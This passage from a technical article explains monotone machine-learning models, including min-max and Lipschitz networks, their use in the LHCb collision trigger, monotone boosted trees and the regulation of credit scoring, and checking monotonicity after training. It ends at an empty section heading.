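To represent functions that aren't convex, a monotone network needs some steps that curve downward. Joseph Sill's min-max network (1998) starts with linear functions whose weights are all positive, divided into groups. It takes the maximum within each group and then the minimum of those maxima. Both operations are increasing, so the network is too. Taking maxima can produce convex shapes, and taking minima can produce concave ones. According to *Neural Likelihoods via Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2018), Sill proved that, with enough groups and functions, the network can approximate any continuous monotone function with finite slopes as closely as desired.

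Three groups with one line each are enough to improve on the ReLU network's fit to √x:

min(4x + 1/16, x + 1/4, x/2 + 1/2)

Each line touches the square-root curve at one point and lies above it elsewhere. The minimum of the lines exceeds the curve by at most 1/16, half the smallest error a convex function can achieve.

The weakness of this design is that each training example adjusts only the parameters of the one line that determines the output for that example. Training never adjusts a line that doesn't determine the output for any example.

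Christian Igel's smooth min-max network (2024) addresses this by replacing the maximum with

(1/β) log(e^(βu) + e^(βv)),

where β sets how closely the formula follows the true maximum. With β = 10, the smooth maximum of 0.5 and 0.4 is about 0.53. About 73% of its slope comes from the larger value and 27% from the smaller, so both lines learn from the example. The formula still increases with u and v, and a similar one replaces the minimum. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) smooths the same network with power means, another kind of average that approaches the true maximum and minimum in the limit.

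Smoothing makes it harder to find the input at which the network's output reaches a given level L. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) explains why this is easy in Sill's version when only one input, u, varies. A line a + wu reaches L at u = (L − a)/w. As u increases, a group reaches L as soon as one of its lines does, and the network reaches L once every group has. In the smooth version every line contributes to the output, so there is no such formula and the program has to search for u.

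### Mixing activations

Another way to get concave shapes is to change the activations. Turning ReLU's graph upside down and back to front gives −max(0, −z), which equals min(0, z). This reflected ReLU is still increasing, but it is concave and levels off on the right instead of the left. One hidden layer of reflected units with non-negative weights can reproduce the three-line curve for √x on the interval from 0 to 1:

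1 + 3 min(0, x − 1/16) + ½ min(0, x − ½) + ½ min(0, x − 1)

*Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* allowed both convex and concave units in 2020. Davor Runje and Sharath Shankaranarayana developed the idea in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023), where each layer divides its units among a convex activation, its concave reflection and a bounded S-shaped activation. *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025) explains that their first layer replaces each weight w with |w| if the feature must raise the output and with −|w| if the feature must lower it, and leaves w unchanged if the feature is unconstrained. The same paper uses only a convex activation for functions that must be convex as well as monotone.

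The builder has to decide in advance how many units get each activation. Runje and Shankaranarayana's proof that the networks can approximate any monotone function also relied on the bounded activation and required networks with more layers as the number of inputs grew. Sartor and colleagues removed both requirements.

### Four layers are enough

Their starting point is that two ReLU-type layers can make a step. Let ReLU′ stand for the reflected version, and consider

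ReLU(ReLU′(αx − 0.5) + 1).

If αx is at least 0.5, the inner activation gives 0, so the result is 1. If αx is −0.5 or less, the inner activation gives −1 or less, and the outer activation makes the result 0. Between these points the output rises in a straight line. With α = 1,000, the rise takes place within 0.0005 of x = 0, and a larger α makes it steeper.

Steps are useful because they can build any monotone function. The isotonic fit to the four cars in the first section was 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4 thousand. A function can match it by starting at 1, adding 1.5 at the second car and adding another 1.5 at the fourth. With several features, the steps need more complicated boundaries, and Sartor and colleagues show how to build them with non-negative weights:

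1. For each pair of data points with different outputs, a unit in the first layer separates the higher-valued point from the lower-valued one with a flat boundary.
2. The second layer combines these boundaries into regions. Each region contains one data point and excludes all points with higher values.
3. The third layer combines the regions to mark, for each data point, all the points whose values are at least as high.
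4. The output layer adds the increase from each value to the next.

A network with non-negative weights and three hidden layers, four layers in all, can provably approximate any monotone function at any finite set of points as closely as desired if the weights are large enough. The activations must be increasing and must level off on alternating sides from one hidden layer to the next.

If a monotone network matches a continuous monotone function at every point of a fine enough grid, the error between the grid points is also limited. Both the network and the function are increasing, so within any cell of the grid both lie between their shared values at the cell's lowest and highest corners. The theorem limits the number of layers but not their width, and the construction can need a first-layer unit for every pair of points.

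Earlier theorems used an activation that jumps from 0 to 1. Daniels and Velikova's network needed more hidden layers than inputs, and in 2022 Mikulincer and Reichman reduced this to four layers in total. But the jumping activation is flat everywhere else, so networks that use it cannot be trained in the ordinary way. The new theorem extends the four-layer result to activations that people train with.

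The theorem also implies that a ReLU network whose weights are all negative or zero can approximate any monotone function, even though one with non-negative weights cannot. Two layers of non-positive weights reverse the order twice, so together they form an increasing function. The minus signs also turn the ReLU between those layers into its reflection, −ReLU(−x). A four-layer network of this kind therefore alternates between ReLU and its reflection, as the theorem requires.

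In practice, Sartor and colleagues choose the activation for each weight according to its sign. A positive weight w contributes w × ReLU(x), and a negative one contributes w × ReLU(−x). For example, a weight of 2 gives 2 max(0, x), while a weight of −2 gives −2 max(0, −x), which equals 2 min(0, x). Neither function decreases as x grows, so the network is monotone whatever weights training produces.

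The table compares this design with other monotone models on five public datasets. The first three columns show the percentage of correct predictions, and the last two show prediction errors, where lower is better.

| Model | Reoffending (COMPAS) | Loan defaults | Heart disease | Blog comments | Fuel economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3 | 65.2 | 89 | 0.154 | 10.31 |
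| Deep lattice network | 67.9 | 65.1 | 86 | 0.161 | 13.34 |
| Min-max network | 67.8 | 64.9 | 75 | 0.163 | 10.14 |
| Mixed activations (Runje and Shankaranarayana) | 69.2 | 65.3 | 89 | 0.154 | 8.37 |
| Sign chooses activation (Sartor and colleagues) | 69.5 | 65.4 | 94 | 0.149 | 7.34 |

The new design had the best result on every dataset, but the simplest method did almost as well on reoffending, loans and blog comments. Only 4 of 13, 5 of 28 and 8 of 280 features in those datasets, respectively, had to be monotone, so the constraint may have mattered little there. The new design's lead was larger on heart disease and on fuel economy, where the dataset has only 398 cars.

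### Learning the curves themselves

The monotone Kolmogorov–Arnold networks of Krasnov and colleagues learn an increasing curve for every connection instead of using a fixed activation. Their main theorem concerns networks that turn each input into a list of numbers, placing similar inputs close together. If a smooth network sorts a dataset into separate ball-shaped groups this way, a monotone network can produce the same groups using lists at most twice as long.

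The idea is to split each non-monotone output into a rising part and a falling part. For example, |x − 3| is the sum of max(0, x − 3), which rises, and max(0, 3 − x), which falls. The monotone network stores the first part and the negative of the second, so neither stored number decreases as x increases. Subtracting the second stored number from the first recovers |x − 3|. That subtraction happens outside the monotone network, so the theorem doesn't mean that a monotone prediction can match a non-monotone one.

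Krasnov and colleagues also tested how well such networks learn increasing polynomials. With six inputs, an ordinary Kolmogorov–Arnold network overfitted so badly that its median squared error on new examples was 16,063. The monotone version had an error of 0.05, and Igel's smooth min-max network had an error of 0.02. On public datasets, the monotone version performed about as well as the best alternatives.

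### Integrating a positive function

All these designs restrict how the layers work. Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, left the layers alone and used the fact that a function with a positive slope is increasing. They train an ordinary network to output the slope f, and a final step makes that output positive. The prediction is the area under the slope:

F(x) = F(0) + ∫₀ˣ f(t) dt

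The slope can rise and fall as long as it stays positive, so F can be convex in one place and concave in another. Any increasing function with a continuous slope is the integral of that slope, so a large enough network can approximate it. Other features can enter both the slope and the starting value F(0) without restriction. But this construction guarantees monotonicity only in x, because a positive slope can still shrink as another feature grows.

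A computer estimates the integral from the slope at a limited number of points, and the estimate may not be monotone even though the exact integral is. For example, a program might use only the two end points, 0 and x, and multiply their average slope by x. If the slope is 1 at x = 0 and x = 1 but drops to 0.01 at x = 1.1, the estimate falls from 1 at x = 1 to about 0.56 at x = 1.1. Wehenkel and Louppe used a much more accurate method, but it also needs more points when the slope changes quickly. A builder who needs a strict guarantee therefore has to control the integration error as well.

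The model represents probability distributions by transforming data into simple random noise and back. This transformation must be reversible, and a strictly increasing function always is. The model beat other monotone transformations on four of six standard datasets and was the best of all the models compared on two.

### Adding a linear term

The other alternative starts with a network g that can slope downwards, but only up to a known limit. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, add enough upward slope to cancel the steepest possible fall:

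f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the monotone inputs)

Here λ is a Lipschitz constant, which means that if one input changes by some amount, g changes by at most λ times that amount. Suppose λ = 2 and a monotone input rises by 0.1. Then g can fall by at most 0.2, while the linear term rises by exactly 0.2, so f cannot fall. In general, g's slope in each input lies between −λ and λ, so f's slope in each monotone input lies between 0 and 2λ.

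The program enforces the limit on g by rescaling the weights. One version caps the absolute value of each first-layer weight and, in later layers, the sum of the absolute values of the weights entering each unit. If the activation doesn't magnify changes, each layer magnifies a change by at most its cap, and the product of the caps is λ.

The limit on g's slope has to be measured against the sum of the sizes of the changes in all inputs. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023) explain in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* why using straight-line distance instead would be too restrictive. For f to be flat in two monotone inputs at once, g must have a slope of −λ in both, which makes its steepest slope by straight-line distance about 1.4λ and exceeds the limit of λ.

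ReLU is also a poor choice here, because g has to fall at its maximum rate to make f flat, and an inactive ReLU unit passes on no change. Kitouni and colleagues use GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values in a layer, or in small groups within it. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it passes on changes at full strength.

Nolte and colleagues show that, with a suitable way of limiting the weights, these networks can approximate any monotone function whose slopes stay within the limit. On COMPAS, a network with 37 parameters reached 69.3% accuracy. But f can never be steeper than 2λ in a monotone input or λ in any other, so the builder must choose λ large enough to fit the real relationship. The same limit means that a small error in the inputs can cause only a small error in the output.

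### Selecting collisions at LHCb

This design was built for LHCb, one of the experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The detector records about 30 million proton collision events a second, or roughly 5 terabytes of data, which is too much to store. Software called the trigger must decide in real time which events to keep, and the rest are lost. Its first stage reduces the rate to about one million events a second, and its second stage to about 100,000.

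One of the trigger's main tasks is to find particles containing a beauty or charm quark, which typically travel up to about a centimetre before decaying. In the first stage, Kitouni and colleagues' network uses four measurements of each possible decay, and its score must increase with two of them. One is the decay products' total momentum at right angles to the beam. The other measures how clearly their tracks miss the collision point, and it tends to be larger for particles that lived longer.

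An unconstrained network learned to reject the most displaced decays. Few heavy particles live that long, and in the training data the largest displacements came more often from background, such as particles striking the detector material. Rejecting them raised the overall share of heavy particles the network kept, but it discarded the longest-lived ones, which often interest physicists most. The network would also have discarded unknown particles with even longer lifetimes, which no training set could include.

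In simulations, the monotone network kept a nearly constant share of particles with lifetimes above a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The constraint lowered overall efficiency, the share of wanted particles kept, by a few percentage points. Boosted decision trees with monotonicity constraints also kept the long-lived particles, but their jagged boundary between accepted and rejected events would have complicated later measurements.

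LHCb had planned to use boosted trees based on those from the collider's previous run, but chose the monotone network instead. The network was also four times faster, and it was selecting real collisions by 2022.

Monotone networks also replaced boosted trees in the second stage. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes one network for decays reconstructed from two particles and another for those reconstructed from three. Four of the first network's nine inputs are monotone, as are seven of the second's 17, and all of these measure either sideways momentum or displacement. In *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, Schulte, Delaney and colleagues (2023) set λ to 1.75 and 2 so that errors within the detector's normal precision could not change the score much.

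On simulated decays absent from the training data, the two-particle network kept more of the highly displaced particles than an unconstrained network of the same size, but its efficiency still dropped at the largest displacements. Delaney and colleagues attribute the drop to the unconstrained inputs, which can look much more like background in those decays. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that the new networks perform better than the trees used in the previous run.

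LHCb has since used the slope limit, without the linear term, in networks that identify electrons and muons. *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports that these networks have been running stably in production. In simulations of normal conditions, they performed as well as networks with effectively no limit. When the simulation shifted two muon detectors by 20 millimetres in opposite directions, the slope-limited network still recognised 83% of muons, compared with 75% for the other. Shifts that large are not expected in practice, and smaller ones barely affected either network.

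*Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues, 2026), the newest report on the monotone networks, is less favourable. It found that the second-stage networks still selected fewer particles at long lifetimes. The average number of visible collisions per proton-bunch crossing has risen from 1.1 to 5.3 since the earlier runs. The software can therefore mistakenly combine tracks from different collisions into what looks like a very long-lived particle. These false candidates can lead a network to penalise long lifetimes.

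The monotonicity guarantee does not prevent this, because lifetime is not one of the inputs. Displacement tends to grow with lifetime, but the other inputs change too, and the guarantee applies only when they stay fixed. In one simulated decay, the two-particle network's efficiency fell by about 2.5 percentage points for each extra picosecond beyond four. Albrecht and colleagues then added a training penalty on the link between score and lifetime, which reduced the fall to about 1.1 points. For the three-particle network, the penalty reduced it from about 2.2 points to 0.7, though the 0.7 has a margin of error of 0.55.

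## How do boosted trees enforce monotonicity, and why do lenders use it?

LHCb replaced its boosted trees with monotone networks, but Yew Lee Tan's *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* describes boosted trees with monotonicity constraints as increasingly standard in credit modelling. Simpler points-based scorecards still dominate much of regulated lending, though.

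A decision tree sorts cases using yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant uses more than half of their credit limit. Each final group, called a leaf, has a single predicted value. Boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. As with ensembles of lattices, the whole model is monotone if every tree is.

XGBoost and LightGBM, two open-source boosting libraries, make the constraint easy to use. The user assigns each feature a 1 for increasing, a −1 for decreasing or a 0 for no constraint, and the library enforces these choices as it grows the trees.

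### Two rules for growing a tree

A tree grows by splitting one group at a time. For each possible question, the library calculates the prediction on either side and how much the split would reduce the training error, then chooses the best split. Monotonicity adds two rules:

1. If the question is about a monotone feature and the two predictions would be in the wrong order, reject the split.
2. After accepting a split on a monotone feature, take the midpoint of the two predictions. No later prediction on the lower side may exceed it, and no later prediction on the higher side may fall below it.

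Suppose a lender wants the predicted chance of default never to fall as utilisation (the share of a credit limit in use) rises. The first split is at 50% utilisation. Of the 100 past borrowers at or below that level, 10 defaulted, and of the 100 above it, 30 did. The predicted chance of default rises from 10% to 30% across the split, so the library accepts it.

The next split divides the low-utilisation group by time in the current job, which has no constraint. Of the 90 borrowers who had been in their job for over a year, 5 defaulted, and so did 5 of the 10 with newer jobs. Without the second rule, the tree would predict 50% for a low-utilisation applicant with a new job, but only 30% if the same applicant used more of their limit. The first rule misses this because the second question is not about utilisation. The second rule caps every prediction on the low-utilisation side at 20%, the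 midpoint of 10% and 30%:

| Applicant | Utilisation up to 50%, first rule only | Utilisation up to 50%, both rules | Utilisation above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New job | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Over a year in job | 5.6% | 5.6% | 30% |

The two rules are enough to guarantee monotonicity in any tree of this kind. Two applicants who differ only in utilisation follow the same path until a split on utilisation separates them. After that split, the applicant with lower utilisation can only reach leaves with values at or below the midpoint, while the other can only reach leaves with values at or above it.

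This guarantee depends on the training program, as it does for lattices, because a tree's formula doesn't keep its leaf values in order. But a program can easily check a finished tree by comparing every pair of leaves that two applicants could reach if they differed only in the monotone feature.

The monotonicity guarantee doesn't cover every library option. According to LightGBM's *Parameters*, the library cannot constrain a categorical feature. It can also fit a sloping line in each leaf instead of a single value, but it then enforces the constraint only when choosing splits, not when fitting the lines. A model trained with both monotone constraints and sloping lines may therefore not be monotone.

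Missing values also need care because they have no place in the order. Both libraries learn from the data which side of a split to send them to, so an applicant with no recorded income might score better than one with a low recorded income.

### Why the midpoint is too strict

The midpoint rule can exclude monotone trees. Suppose the tree had first split the high-utilisation group by time in job. If 12 of the 20 borrowers with new jobs defaulted, and 18 of the other 80, the tree would predict 60% for those with new jobs and 22.5% for the rest. Predicting 50% for low-utilisation applicants with new jobs would then preserve monotonicity, since the same applicants would get 60% at high utilisation, but the midpoint rule would still cap their prediction at 20%.

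*A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) proposed two replacements. Both limit the predictions on each side of a split by the actual predictions on the other side, and update those limits as the tree grows. After each new split, the program moves back up the tree and, at each split on a monotone feature, checks the leaves on the opposite side.

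The faster method stores one upper and one lower limit for each leaf. In the example, it caps the whole low-utilisation side at 22.5%, the lowest prediction on the high-utilisation side. The slower method keeps separate limits for different parts of a leaf, so it compares new jobs only with new jobs and allows the full 50%.

Auguste and colleagues also changed how the library chooses splits. It normally picks the split with the largest immediate benefit, but a monotone split near the top of a tree restricts every leaf below it, so its overall value is lower than its immediate benefit. They therefore multiplied the benefit of such splits by a factor that grows with depth. At one setting, the factor is zero for the first two levels, one half for the third and three quarters for the fourth.

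In tests on the Adult income data, the predicted chance of a high income had to rise with age, education and hours worked. The best combination of these changes reduced the loss by up to 1% early in training compared with LightGBM's midpoint rule, but by only about 0.1% at the point where the model performed best. Later trees probably recover much of the accuracy lost to the midpoint rule. For example, a later tree can split on the job first and then on utilisation, which lets it treat new jobs separately. The faster method with the depth factor did almost as well as the slower one, which could take up to twice as long as the midpoint rule in extreme cases.

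LightGBM now offers both methods and the depth factor, but it still uses the midpoint rule by default, even though its documentation says the rule "over-constrains the predictions". A builder who only switches on the constraint therefore gets the strictest version. XGBoost's faster training methods save time by considering only a limited number of thresholds for each feature. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* tutorial warns that the constraint may rule out all of them, which stops the tree from growing, and suggests allowing more thresholds.

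### Why lenders want the constraint

Lenders use monotone models partly because they have to explain refusals. If a refusal letter gives high credit utilisation as a reason, the applicant will probably take it as advice to pay down their balance. In an unconstrained model, doing so could raise the predicted risk. A monotonicity constraint on utilisation prevents this, provided nothing else changes. The predicted risk may not fall either, since a tree's prediction changes only when an input crosses one of its thresholds.

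The other reason lenders use monotonicity constraints is internal review. Banks have validators, who examine a model independently of the people who built it. Tan writes that validators would reject a scorecard in which higher utilisation lowered the estimated risk, however well it fitted the data. A monotonicity constraint on utilisation rules this out for every applicant.

### What the rules require

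None of the main US or EU rules on credit scoring requires a monotone model. US Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific reasons or a notice of the right to receive them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.

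But the reasons need not make sense to the applicant. The lender must disclose "age of automobile" if that was a real reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. It need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can cite "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short or too long. A lender could therefore comply while using a model that penalised low utilisation in some cases, as long as it named the factor accurately.

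The interpretation also leaves lenders some choice in how they select the reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who barely passed. Suppose those people average 40 points for utilisation and 30 for length of credit history, while a refused applicant gets 15 and 25. The shortfalls are 25 and 5, so utilisation is the main reason. Boosted trees don't award separate points for each factor, because one tree can split on several. The lender therefore needs another way to divide the score among the factors, which monotonicity doesn't provide.

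In a 2022 circular, the CFPB warned lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons for refusing credit. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, but the duty itself remains in Regulation B. The bureau amended the regulation in April 2026, effective 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists changes to the rules on discrimination, discouraging applicants and special lending programmes, but none to those on refusal notices.

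Bank supervisors have separate guidance on managing model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. It recommends that banks document a model's design and assumptions, test it, and have independent experts challenge it. For models whose theory is hard to assess, it suggests measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models. A monotonicity constraint can help with this review. The guidance sets no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, but supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

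The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers boosted trees but excludes generative AI and AI agents. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance and rescinded its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models. The OCC has since published a framework for supervising AI. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework does not address models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

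From 1 January 2027, Colorado law will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions affecting customers (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Banks must also show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan and let them correct mistakes. These duties concern the accuracy of the inputs, which a monotonicity guarantee does not cover.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It requires risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and appropriate accuracy, and gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. It doesn't require models to be monotonic or to meet any other shape constraint. The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them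 for credit scoring until as late as December 2027, so lenders need to check which date now applies.

In an October 2026 paper, Tan writes that the 2011 US guidance turns validators' expectation of monotonicity into a requirement. By then that guidance was no longer in force, and its replacement contains no such requirement. Elsewhere Tan more carefully calls strict monotonicity in every raw input a "normative commitment" and "not a regulatory mandate".

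### From payment history to score

Lenders usually condense a borrower's raw monthly records into summary features, such as an average or a maximum, before giving them to a credit model. The library's constraint applies only to those features, so they must themselves be monotone in the original records for the score to be monotone in those records.

Suppose a borrower's utilisation over six months was 20%, 30%, 90%, 40%, 85% and 50%. The table shows what happens to four common summaries if the fourth month had been 95% instead of 40%:

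| Summary | Original history | Fourth month at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 52.5% | 61.7% |
| Highest month | 90% | 95% |
| Months above 80% | 2 | 3 |
| Latest month | 50% | 50% |

None of the four summaries can fall when any month's utilisation rises. If they feed a boosted model whose predicted risk never falls as any of them rises, then higher utilisation in any month on record can't lower the predicted risk. The lender gets this guarantee using standard software and summaries it may already have.

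A monotonic constraint on a feature that summarises a trend does not guarantee that the score is monotonic in the underlying history. In the original history, utilisation rose by 30 percentage points, from 20% in the first month to 50% in the last. If the first month had been 45%, the rise would have been only 5 points. A model that treats a larger rise as riskier could then give the borrower a better score for having owed more in the past. The constraint on the feature would still hold, so a validator who looked only at the features would see nothing wrong.

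Tan notes that many lenders use such trend summaries, so their models are monotone in the features but not in the underlying records. Tan argues for the stricter standard of monotonicity in the records, because owing more in any month can then never improve the score, which makes the direction of each reason unambiguous. To meet this standard, the lender must give up some summaries that help to predict default.

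Tan may exclude more summaries than necessary. One of them is the time since a borrower last exceeded a limit. Raising any month's utilisation can only shorten that time or leave it unchanged, so a decreasing constraint on this feature would preserve the guarantee. The lender would have to record borrowers who never exceeded the limit as having the longest possible time, because recording them as zero or missing could put them in the wrong place in the order.

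## Can an ordinary network be trained first and checked or corrected afterwards?

Lattices, monotone networks and constrained trees restrict the model before training starts. A builder can instead train an ordinary network with a penalty that discourages violations of the shape constraint, then either prove that none remain or correct the outputs.

### Penalties at sampled points

Joseph Sill, who designed the min-max network, and Yaser Abu-Mostafa proposed "monotonicity hints" in the 1990s. Their method draws random pairs of inputs whose order is known and penalises the network for ranking them the wrong way round. Many later penalties use slopes instead. At each training step, Liu and colleagues draw 1,024 new points from the whole box and add to the loss

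λ × the average of max(0, −slope)²,

summed over the monotone features. A point adds nothing if the slope there is positive, and λ sets how much the penalty counts against accuracy.

They also had to add the small margin b mentioned in the first section. Their printed formula, max(b, −slope)², can't raise the lowest slope to zero because it stays constant for slopes between −b and 0. A penalty of max(0, b − slope)² would work, since it pushes every slope up to at least b.

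Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, argue that slope penalties lack a reference for how the output should behave. For each monotone feature, their method fits a straight line to the network's predictions on a batch of training examples. It then sorts the examples by prediction and penalises every step where the prediction rises by less than the line. They report better accuracy on simulated data and on ride-hailing trips in Chicago, where the number of trips should rise with features such as employment density.

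But this penalty doesn't measure monotonicity. Suppose a feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the network predicts 0, 3 and 4. The fitted line rises by 2 per step, so the method penalises the last rise of 1, although the predictions increase throughout. If the network instead predicts 0, −1 and −2, the line matches the predictions exactly, so the penalty is zero. Better accuracy with this penalty therefore isn't evidence that the network has become more monotone.

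### Why a clean sample proves little

Even a well-designed penalty acts only at the points it samples, and a test of the finished network checks only the points it samples. If violations fill a share p of the box, the chance that n random points all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 1,024, that is about 36%. If a test of 1,024 random points finds no violations, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that violations fill less than about 0.3% of the box.

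Random checks are more likely to miss a violation when there are many features. With ten features, a violation that covers a tenth of each feature's range fills one ten-billionth of the input space. A million random points would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it.

Liu and colleagues expected their samples to cover the inputs well, because training takes thousands of steps and each step uses new points. But the network changes at each step, so most of those points were tested on earlier versions of it. They acknowledged that sampling could fail on a dataset of blog posts with 276 features, so they first condensed the unconstrained features into ten numbers.

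Plotting one feature at a time is no safer, as the COMPAS example in the first section showed. Liu and colleagues had trained that network with a penalty meant to make its output monotone in a person's numbers of adult convictions, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours and other convictions.

A simple formula shows how every single-feature plot can look monotone when a joint change breaks the order. Let x and y run from 0 to 1, and let

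f(x, y) = x + y − 3xy.

From the record (0, 0), raising either feature alone to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, but raising both lowers it to −1. Neither single-feature plot from (0, 0) shows the violation at (1, 0), where raising y alone lowers the output from 1 to −1.

### Proving that no slope is negative

To rule out violations everywhere, Liu and colleagues search for the lowest slope in the whole box. They start with a two-layer ReLU network,

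f(x) = Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where wᵢ·x is the weighted sum of the inputs for unit i. A unit affects the slope only if it is active, meaning that wᵢ·x + bᵢ is positive. An active unit adds aᵢ times its weight on the feature in question, so the slope is the total over the active units.

They give each unit a binary variable zᵢ, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. These variables have to agree with the input x. If uᵢ and lᵢ are the highest and lowest values of wᵢ·x + bᵢ in the box, two inequalities are enough:

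wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ uᵢzᵢ and wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≥ lᵢ(1 − zᵢ).

The second inequality requires the sum to be at least zero when zᵢ = 1, and the first requires it to be at most zero when zᵢ = 0. Everything is linear except the rule that each zᵢ must be 0 or 1, so this is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard problem for which good solvers exist.

Take a network with one input between 0 and 1:

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 0.5) + 2 ReLU(x − 0.6)

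The network's slope is 2 up to x = 0.5, −1 between 0.5 and 0.6, and 1 after that. Ten random points would all miss the falling stretch about 35% of the time, but the solver is guaranteed to find it. No input can activate only the second unit, which would give a slope of −3, because any x above 0.5 also activates the first. The inequalities exclude that combination, so the solver returns the true minimum slope of −1.

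With 100 units there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, too many to try one by one. The solver first lets each zᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives a result no higher than the true minimum. A result of zero or more would prove monotonicity. If the result is negative, like the −2 in the example, the solver fixes one variable at 0 and then at 1, repeats the calculation for both cases, and drops any case whose result is not negative.

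On a 48-core computer, this took less than 4 seconds for COMPAS networks with 100 units in the first layer. Liu and colleagues say exact solutions are impractical with around 1,000 binary variables, and Salim and colleagues call the method computationally prohibitive for many inputs. The method also works for smooth activations if the builder replaces their slopes with conservative step-function bounds, which requires more binary variables.

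The full procedure alternates between training and proof:

1. Train the network with λ = 1.
2. Find the lowest slope in any monotone feature, or a lower limit on it.
3. If the result is zero or more, stop. Otherwise multiply λ by ten and train again.

Any network this procedure produces is monotone on its box, but the procedure is not guaranteed to finish. Large values of λ sometimes made training fail, and Liu and colleagues then had to take smaller training steps.

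### Deeper networks in blocks of two layers

In a deeper network, the slope depends on which units are active together along each path from input to output. Turning this into a linear problem requires a new binary variable for every path. A network with three hidden layers of 20 units each has 8,000 paths, and Liu and colleagues say solvers could not handle a network of that size within, say, an hour.

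One way to check a trained network is to cut it into blocks of two layers and prove that each block is increasing over the range of values it can receive. A chain of increasing blocks is increasing, so these proofs together show that the whole network is increasing.

However, this test can reject a network that is monotone. Suppose the first block turns x into two numbers, x and 1 − x, and the second block adds twice the first number to the second. The output is x + 1, which increases with x, but the first block fails the test because 1 − x decreases as x increases.

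To avoid such rejections, Liu and colleagues apply the penalty to every block during training, which encourages a network they can prove monotone. They also disconnect half the units at the end of each block from the monotone features, so that those units can respond freely to the other features. The builder therefore has less freedom than with an ordinary network.

Two-layer blocks are still much less restrictive than single layers. A single ReLU layer is sure to be increasing only if none of its weights are negative, and that restriction would bring back the convexity problem. A two-layer block can have negative contributions and still be increasing, as long as positive ones always outweigh them. In one of the proved networks, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from monotone features to the output had a negative product of weights, so checking the signs of the weights could not have proved that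 network monotone.

### How accurate the proved networks were

Liu and colleagues compared their networks with other monotone models on four datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on new examples, except for blog comments, where it gives the prediction error and lower is better.

| Model | Reoffending (COMPAS) | Blog comments | Loan defaults | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
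| Isotonic regression | 67.6 | 0.203 | 62.1 | – |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 68.5 | 0.176 | 63.7 | 64.4 |
| Crystals lattice ensemble | 66.3 | 0.164 | 65.0 | 65.3 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9 | 0.161 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Min-max network | 67.8 | 0.163 | 64.9 | 64.3 |
| Non-negative weights | 67.3 | 0.168 | 65.1 | 64.7 |
| Penalty and proof | 68.8 | 0.158 | 65.2 | 66.3 |

The proved networks came first on every dataset, but often by very little. On COMPAS, they classified about four more of the 1,235 people in the test set correctly than boosted trees did. On loans, their lead over deep lattice networks was 0.1 percentage points, no more than the margin of error. But they were also smaller, with 8,492 parameters on blog comments compared with 27,903 for the deep lattice network.

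The X-ray comparison gives the new method an advantage. All the models used an existing image network to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers. Liu and colleagues trained that image network further together with their own, while the lattices and boosted trees had to use its original output. When Liu and colleagues also left the image network unchanged, their model's accuracy was 62.3%, lower than any other result in that column.

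Their main argument for proving monotonicity after training was that built-in designs were too restrictive or too complicated. That argument is weaker now, because the network by Sartor and colleagues, whose activation depends on the sign of each weight, did slightly better on COMPAS, loans and blog comments than the networks proved monotonic after training. The two comparisons give identical figures for deep lattices and min-max networks on these datasets, so the results are probably comparable.

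### Violations as training data

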